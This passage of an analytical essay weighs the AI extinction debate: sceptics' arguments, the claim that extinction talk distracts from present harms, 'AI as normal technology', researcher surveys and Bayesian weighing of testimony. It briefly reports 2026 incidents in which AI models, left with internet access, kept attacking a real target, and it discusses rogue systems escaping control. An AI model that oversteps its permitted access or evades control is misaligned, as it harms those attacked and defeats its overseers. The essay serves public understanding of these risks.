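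While still at Meta, LeCun wrote that a "doomer" who keeps working on AGI must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else have a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. But someone may also work on AGI because they expect others to build it anyway and would prefer that careful people lead the work. That reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, but it need not be dishonest. In October 2026 LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that effective altruists inside the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". The Financial Times had reported that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work might do serious harm. These staff may be wrong about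 the danger, but they are not inventing it to sell software.

### What a motive can show

Showing that someone gains from a belief does not show that the belief is false, just as the profits of smoke alarm companies do not show that fires are harmless. Ng and LeCun both knew this, since each also gave reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, but newspaper accounts of their dispute with Hinton often left those reasons out.

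Motives matter when someone asks to be believed without giving reasons, as the signers of the extinction statement did. An outsider could reasonably give little weight to Altman's signature, because he might have signed for business reasons whatever he thought of the danger. Discounting every company executive would still leave Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto. But anyone can examine an argument without trusting the person who made it, so Russell's argument about the robot that fetches coffee would be no stronger or weaker if it had come from a lobbyist.

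Ng's written statement to the Senate contains an argument of this kind. He imagined one way in which AI might cause extinction in the next hundred years and estimated the chance of each step:

- One of the world's leading AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

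Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation an illustration with debatable assumptions, but he believed the true risk was tiny. He suggested that people overestimate it because vivid disasters come easily to mind, and quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on that tendency. Kahneman had just put his name to Hinton and Bengio's proposals on extreme AI risks, so he evidently did not think the tendency was reason enough to dismiss those risks.

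The weakest step is probably the one about other AI systems. If companies train their leading models on similar data by similar methods, a fault that turns one model against people may well be present in the others, making them poor safeguards. The second figure should be the chance that they fail given that the first system has gone wrong, which could be far higher than 1 in 100. Someone who gave each step a 1 in 10 chance would get 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's result. Choosing between those figures requires knowledge of how AI systems fail and how well people guard dangerous weapons, and Ng's investments are not evidence about either.

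## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the 2023 warnings as strongly as LeCun did, though nobody could plausibly accuse them of protecting the AI industry. They thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and polluted information.

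On 17 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors held an online event to look back at their paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". VentureBeat reported that Mitchell recalled hurrying to write it because language models were about to take off and there was still nothing to cite about their harms. Gebru said the paper had entirely missed the exploitation of workers who moderate toxic text for AI companies. The pause letter, dated 22 March, cited the paper, although Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors rejected the letter's assumptions.

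The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support its claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. Gebru wrote on Twitter that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". The news site ForkLog quoted her as saying that a main point of the paper was that claiming such intelligence for LLMs causes one of their biggest harms. Her complaint was fair about the claim of intelligence but less fair about the risks, since the paper does describe serious risks to society.

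The four named authors replied formally on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but listed dangers they considered more pressing. In the passages PC Gamer quoted, they accused companies of exploiting workers and committing "massive data theft", and said that synthetic media was damaging the information people rely on. They also objected to the growing power of a few people. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions. The letter had described society adapting to disruption by AI, but they refused to treat the race for larger models as inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

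### A real danger can still be a distraction

The critics' case contains three claims, and people often treat them as one:

- The danger of extinction is unreal.
- Attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms.
- Speaking of machines as actors hides the people responsible for what the machines do.

Bender thinks the danger is unreal largely because she believes LLMs lack understanding, but the claims about displacement and responsibility do not depend on that. In 2020 many hospitals postponed cancer screening to cope with Covid-19. The virus was real, and the delays still harmed people with undetected cancers. Similarly, AI might threaten humanity even if hearings about the threat used up time that legislators would otherwise have spent on discriminatory software. And the people who built a machine that escaped human control would still be responsible for building it.

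Even if extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, that would not show that the risk of extinction is small or that the attention to it was a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on how likely extinction is and how much damage is done by neglecting present harms.

### Machines as actors

In testimony to a committee of Congress, Bender recommended talking about "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence" to keep attention on the people responsible. She said "automation" prompts useful questions about who is automating a task and why, who benefits, who is harmed, and what the people harmed can do about it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she traced the term "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project and argued that it was a marketing term even then. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play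 chess, match photographs of faces and write text, as if these were all one technology.

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, made the wider case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse are spreading the same hype, because both greatly overrate the technology.

The break-ins of 2026 are a good test of Bender's questions. A headline about an AI system that hacked a company leaves out the testers who told it to attack something and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Asking her questions would bring the testers' role to light, but it would not explain why one model stopped when it recognised a real target while another carried on. That explanation requires a description of how the models behave. Describing their behaviour doesn't excuse the people responsible, just as saying that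 a dog bit the postman doesn't excuse its owner. Bengio wrote about what AI agents "seek" in the same post in which he held the companies responsible.

This way of speaking can hide responsibility, though it doesn't have to. Talk of safety can also hide information. OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its training data, and at the March event Bender complained that the company called this secrecy a matter of safety. Whatever the company's reasons, outsiders could not check the data for bias or for work taken without permission.

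### The ideology behind the warnings

In their March statement, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist" organisation and associated longtermism with hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, largely because so many people may live then. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that critics traced longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement.

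Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this criticism in a 2024 paper. They grouped longtermism and effective altruism with five related movements, including transhumanism, which advocates using technology to radically improve human beings. They called the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials, and argued that it inherited ideas from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and supplied much of the motive for building AGI. In their view, eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement and help explain why its products harm marginalised groups.

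Where an idea came from does not show whether it is true, and people can fear extinction without being longtermists. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is 800 million deaths. Longtermism matters much more when the chance is tiny. At Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss among living people is 800 deaths, which many ordinary dangers exceed. Counting ten trillion future people as well raises the expected loss to about a million. Gebru and Torres therefore have a good objection to anyone who uses imagined populations to make a tiny risk outweigh everything else, but a much weaker one to Hinton, who thinks the risk is large.

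Some sceptics are also closer to the ideology than some of those who gave the warnings. Sutton hopes that humanity will be proud to give way to digital minds, which resembles what Gebru and Torres condemn. Hinton and Bengio want to prevent such a succession.

Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can specify the tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. The two therefore advised researchers to build well-defined systems. People who warned of extinction could fully agree with that advice, since it is a reason not to build AGI.

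### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The claim that extinction talk displaces concern about present harms is easier to test than claims about ideology. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

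The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

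The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

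In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so reading about existential risk may still lower these ratings slightly but is unlikely to lower them much.

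Participants also may not have imagined the outcomes carefully, since they rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms. It is hard to see how biased software could matter as much as the end of humanity.

A more serious limitation is that participants rated each danger separately, so they could be very worried about all of them, whereas a front page has room for only a few stories and a legislature has time for only a few bills. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, on people who had already lived through a year of news about extinction. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

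Worry about one danger might even increase worry about another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument, citing the Zurich experiments. The rise of 0.18 in the first experiment fits this view, but the rise in the third was smaller and not significant after adjustment. The evidence for a helpful effect is therefore no better than the evidence for a harmful one.

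Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They found that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who warn of extinction and want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

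### Legislators and funders

The critics worried at least as much about extinction talk distracting people in power as about it distracting the general public. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that ideas about superintelligence were becoming more prominent in high-level policy discussions, citing the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after he met the heads of AI companies. That year, the executive committee of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, issued a statement with more than 250 other signatories. They told policymakers that researchers had already developed tools for auditing and resisting harmful AI, and asked them to make full use of these tools.

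Sinha (2026) renewed the complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" talk about AI policy in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter. But a month dominated by safety news does not show that any government dropped a measure against present harms.

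Some evidence suggests that governments did not stop working on present harms. American state legislators introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024, the year of the fight over California's SB 1047, and passed dozens. That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction talk severely displaced other work, but nobody knows how many bills legislators would have passed if the extinction statement had never appeared. A proper test might compare committee hours, staff and budgets before and after May 2023 in legislatures that took up extinction risk and in those that did not.

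If extinction warnings take anything away from work on present harms, it is most likely money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially because researchers have limited resources. A public agency with a fixed budget does have to choose between the two, but a private foundation that exists to prevent catastrophes might have spent the same money on pandemics or nuclear weapons and none of it on biased software. Anyone who blames the warnings for a shortage of funds would need to show where the money would otherwise have gone.

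### What counts as urgent

In May 2023, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the extinction statement. They allowed that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI system wiping out humanity, but they objected to the word "priority". A global priority should be urgent as well as important, they argued, and the world already faced a pandemic, a war that threatened to become nuclear, and climate change. They also expected malicious or reckless people to use AI to do whatever a rogue system might eventually do alone, and to do it much sooner.

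They then told the signers that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If such systems were a long way off, they argued, more urgent harms should come first. They doubted that a society that would not deal with its present harms could manage future ones.

A distant danger can still need early work if protection takes a long time to prepare. Bengio made this point about climate change. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answered with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle justifies studying extinction, but it doesn't determine what share of a budget the research should get.

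The other half of the dilemma has since become harder to answer. Anthropic kept building AI after Hubinger, its head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan would presumably ask why it had not shut down its data centres.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan later developed a fuller alternative to the warnings with Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student and his co-author on the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They still considered AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

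Their argument begins with the stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to take decades too. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

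AI spreads most slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal of little help to doctors who had not yet noticed the illness. In a more encouraging example, Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton predicted their replacement.

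Kapoor and Narayanan's second argument separates capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model may be capable of running a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Many people who warn of extinction assume that very capable machines will become powerful, and therefore try to give them good goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather keep the machines from gaining that much power. For example, they would not give Russell's coffee robot the means to disable the person.

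They proposed ordinary engineering methods for this. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, and auditors and monitors look for faults. They also expected a machine that took its instructions too literally to fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, people would stop giving it tasks.

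They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm that nobody intended, the most "speculative" of the risks they considered. By this they meant that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. That is a reason to do the research, and they recommended more money for it. But a speculative risk is not necessarily small. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and nobody would have ignored that risk before further observations settled the question.

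### Resilience and its limits

Melanie Mitchell argued that society has many protective layers, and this account explains how they work. Financial controls, safety regulators, liability law and email filters can all help prevent a capable machine from causing a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan called the corresponding policy "resilience", which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so Kapoor and Narayanan would rely mainly on mail filters, browsers and staff training. They opposed "nonproliferation", or restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if the restriction fails.

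Most of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology", including early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and research on risks, would help whichever side is right. The paper acknowledges that others would not. Open models and competition make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

The 2026 break-ins support the principle of least privilege, since most of them depended on internet access that the models were not supposed to have. But they count against Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that early trials would catch unsuitable behaviour, because Anthropic's trials did not. Competition may also push companies to give machines power voluntarily, as Tegmark feared. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that unsafe firms tend to lose, and noted that self-driving companies with poor safety records had mostly failed. But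 their analysis left out military AI, where competitors may be least willing to hold back.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence, wrote one of the best-known replies. He thought the crucial question was whether AI could improve itself (recursive self-improvement). An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that the obstacles to an AI gaining power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded. A year after the original essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) repeated many of Alexander's objections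 with newer evidence and suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true.

The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed that AI was changing employment slowly. American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and even jobs that had looked vulnerable were growing. But he thought AI's unforeseen abilities in hacking and biology might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

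In the same reply they conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They expected defenders to benefit, as defenders had from earlier tools for finding software faults, but warned that the change would not be smooth.

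Narayanan has also come to take self-improvement more seriously. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere near it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that people should take it seriously, and that his framework was correct "unless and until" something like it broke the pattern. He still denied that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That November, METR found that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast, which is directly relevant to the condition he had set.

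Narayanan also has critics on the other side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a California State University series on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejected the label "normal" from the standpoint of people who do not want AI in schools. Zuckerman, who sympathised with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, also worried about the word. Bender and Gebru would also be reluctant to accept the essay's assumption that AI is here to stay.

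Mitchell's protective layers are also weaker than she suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remained poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. They complained that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps supported, such as transparency rules and independent audits.

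## Whether the sceptics spoke for most researchers

Several sceptics said that most of their colleagues agreed with them. If so, the famous names on the extinction statement gave the public a misleading picture of the field. According to Ng's paraphrase in *Existential Risk?*, Manning thought a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community was building useful software, did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believed the risks could be mitigated. In the October 2023 post that started his argument with Bengio, LeCun appealed to a "silent majority" of scientists and engineers who, according to VentureBeat, believed in AI's power and reliability.

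Cho went further, telling VentureBeat in June 2023 that people who wanted to save the world from AI were loud but "still a fringe group" in society, and even more so in machine learning. He had just criticised effective altruists in Silicon Valley, so he may have meant that movement rather than everyone worried about AI.

These claims need different evidence. Cho's claim is true of worried researchers in general only if there are very few of them, since a minority of 40 per cent is not a fringe. LeCun is right only if more than half of researchers trust the technology, though they could trust it and still expect a small chance of disaster. Manning's claim requires more than half to reject the safety researchers' views. Believing that the risks can be mitigated is not enough, because the extinction statement itself begins with the word "Mitigating".

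A researcher may be unworried about extinction, think it very unlikely, or think other problems deserve priority. These are three separate opinions. Many people, for example, believe a nuclear war could happen but hardly ever think about it. Someone else might think extinction very unlikely and still call it a priority.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Some of those who warned of extinction also claimed wide support. In spring 2023 the technology critic Tristan Harris publicised the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. Tegmark repeated it in TIME. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace. The group had contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied.

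Melanie Mitchell checked the claim and objected that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher", as quoted in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts had put each extinction question to a random subset of respondents. A general question about extinction got 149 answers. One about people losing control of AI got 162, and 81 is exactly half of that. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin also criticised Tegmark, Harris and Harari for repeating the claim.

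Mitchell's number is correct, but the claim has a worse fault than its small sample. A random subset of 162 people gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to support "roughly half". AI Impacts also asked 559 people about the long-run results of advanced AI, and 48 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome.

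Harris and Tegmark wrongly presented the respondents' views as those of AI researchers in general, although 83 per cent of those contacted had not taken part. They also left out part of the question. AI Impacts had asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and a respondent could expect machines to disempower humanity without expecting everyone to die.

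### The survey of October 2023

AI Impacts ran a much bigger survey in the same month as LeCun's appeal. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) replied.

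The survey's organisers asked all respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Almost all of them also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
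|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Mitchell's figure of 81 people comes from the question about control. Four times as many researchers answered that question in 2023 as in the earlier survey, and again about half gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, so her point about the small sample no longer matters much.

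The median answer also differed between the two wordings of the question. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents gave it the higher median in both years. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, or the difference may be chance, since different people answered each question. The share giving at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for the general wording and 51 per cent for the one that named loss of control. This small difference doubled the median because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10.

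Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The combined forecast from Grace and her colleagues' survey gave an even chance that machines could do every human task by 2047. When the question was about every human occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a rough indication of opinion, not a measurement of the risk.

Some respondents might also have written 5 per cent when they meant something close to zero. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for odds instead of percentages. Grace's reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is good but untested. She said that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

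### The typical estimate and the average one

The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. AI Impacts warns in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that a median of 5 per cent is often misread as meaning that 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster.

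The median chance that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. A change in the highest answers alone could produce this pattern. For example, five imaginary researchers who answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 54 per cent would match the 2022 figures, and lowering the 54 to 29 would match those for 2023.

The median is more useful for judging whom the sceptics spoke for, because it describes a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is more useful for combining everyone's judgement into a single probability when there is no reason to trust one researcher over another. Neither shows how much researchers disagreed. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while almost half gave it at least 10 per cent.

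The surveys do not support the claim by the extinction statement's organisers that a growing number of experts were worried. The median had also been 5 per cent in 2016. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in the summer of 2022 to 38 per cent in October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and all the 2023 warnings. More experts were, however, speaking publicly about extinction.

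### The people who did not answer

Non-response is a bigger problem than sample size, because it does not shrink as the sample grows. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, the share of the whole group giving at least 10 per cent would be about 6 per cent instead of 38. If all of them would have given 10 per cent or more, it would be about 91 per cent. Choosing a figure between these extremes means judging whether worried people were more likely to reply.

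Grace has fairly good evidence that researchers worried about extinction were not much more likely to answer the survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only 10 per cent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everybody else.

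That last result makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the headline figure. It also means that many of the estimates were quick guesses by people who had hardly considered the question, as one would expect from Manning's picture of a busy, quiet majority. Field's smaller survey, in which most researchers had barely heard of instrumental convergence, supports the same conclusion.

Some researchers distrusted the survey because of its questions or the people asking them. Open Philanthropy helped to fund it, and Grace has called it fairly likely that AI will destroy humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents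 to assume that machines would surpass people at everything. The question about long-run outcomes does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and larger shares of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent in answer to those.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation. She suspected that busy senior people would do the same, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She was right about senior people. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to reply, but seniority made little difference to the estimates. Leaving out the ethics conferences may have mattered more, because their attendees are probably more likely to share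 Bender's and Gebru's priorities.

### Surveys that asked something else

The largest recent survey appears to support the sceptics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reported that only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They chose not to ask for probabilities because they thought such questions hide researchers' uncertainty and treat them as if they could see the future.

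The 3,718 people who answered in their own words had very different worries. Malicious use was the most common, at 11 per cent of answers. Misinformation accounted for 9 per cent, jobs for 7 per cent, and bias and privacy for 4 to 5 per cent each. The 3 per cent for extinction does not show that researchers were indifferent to it, since bias and privacy were named almost as rarely. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent said that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. That figure is far above 9 per cent largely because the AI Impacts survey asked people to rate many dangers, while the other survey asked them to name a single worry.

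Karanam acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story". Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, had counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 per cent, which is still a small minority. The true figure may be lower because one answer could count in several categories.

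Non-response was worse in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey than in the AI Impacts survey. They give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who began the survey, and the replies they analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people invited. Respondents were broadly optimistic, with 87 per cent saying that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks. But according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent agreed.

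O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other recent surveys. In one, conducted by the AAAI for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports LeCun's opinion of LLMs, but does not show whether the different machines he expects to replace them would be dangerous. In the same survey, 77 per cent would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the other survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues (2025) classed 41 per cent as seeing both high risks and high benefits, and 21 per cent as simply positive. Neither set of results includes a probability of extinction.

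The best evidence for Manning is an older survey of his own field. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 327 who took part were about 5 per cent of the target group. Of these, 64 per cent disagreed and 36 per cent agreed. Most respondents were on Manning's side before ChatGPT was released, but the minority was far too large to call a fringe.

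### What the majority seems to believe

Of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, so LeCun had a majority on that point. But most respondents also thought that AI might cause extinction or something close to it, and nearly half of the optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Those optimists might have answered LeCun's call to speak up for AI and still disagreed with him that the danger is negligible.

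The median of 5 per cent is lower than Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but half a million times Ng's illustrative figure of 1 in 10 million. The typical respondent's estimate of the risk was therefore proportionally much closer to Hinton's than to Ng's. Cho's "fringe" fairly describes researchers who worry about extinction above all else, but not those who give it a one-in-ten chance.

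Manning's majority exists if he meant people who are busy with other work and do not put extinction first. Grace and her colleagues listed eleven possible dangers, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh in order of respondents' concern. Fifty-five per cent of respondents said that concern about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

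The surveys do not show majority support for everything Hinton and Bengio said either. When asked about Russell's argument, which combines badly specified goals with instrumental convergence, 54 per cent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the survey defined this research to include any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. None of these surveys included a question about whether respondents agreed with the extinction statement itself.

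The estimates are also three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. The researchers who answered in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved several such problems in 2026, and some of those researchers may since have raised or lowered their estimates of the danger.

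## How much the sceptics' testimony should count

Most people never read a survey of AI researchers. They hear that Hinton and Bengio are afraid and that LeCun and Ng are not. Two eminent opinions on each side can cancel out and leave a listener's view unchanged, but only under particular assumptions about the four researchers.

### Testimony in numbers

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then

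new odds = old odds × P(testimony | claim true) ÷ P(testimony | claim false)

The last two terms together make up the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the expert would be twice as likely to give this testimony if the claim were true as if it were false. A ratio of one half is equally strong evidence against the claim. A ratio of 1 means that the expert would be equally likely to give the testimony either way, so it is no evidence.

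The claim has to be definite. Let it be that AI poses a serious danger of extinction, where "serious" means a 10 per cent chance this century, and suppose that if the claim is false the chance is practically nil. Somebody who gives this claim a probability of 20 per cent then hears two warners, each with a ratio of 2, and two sceptics, each with a ratio of one half:

0.25 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.25

The probability is 20 per cent again. The sceptics still made a difference, because the warners alone would have raised it to 50 per cent.

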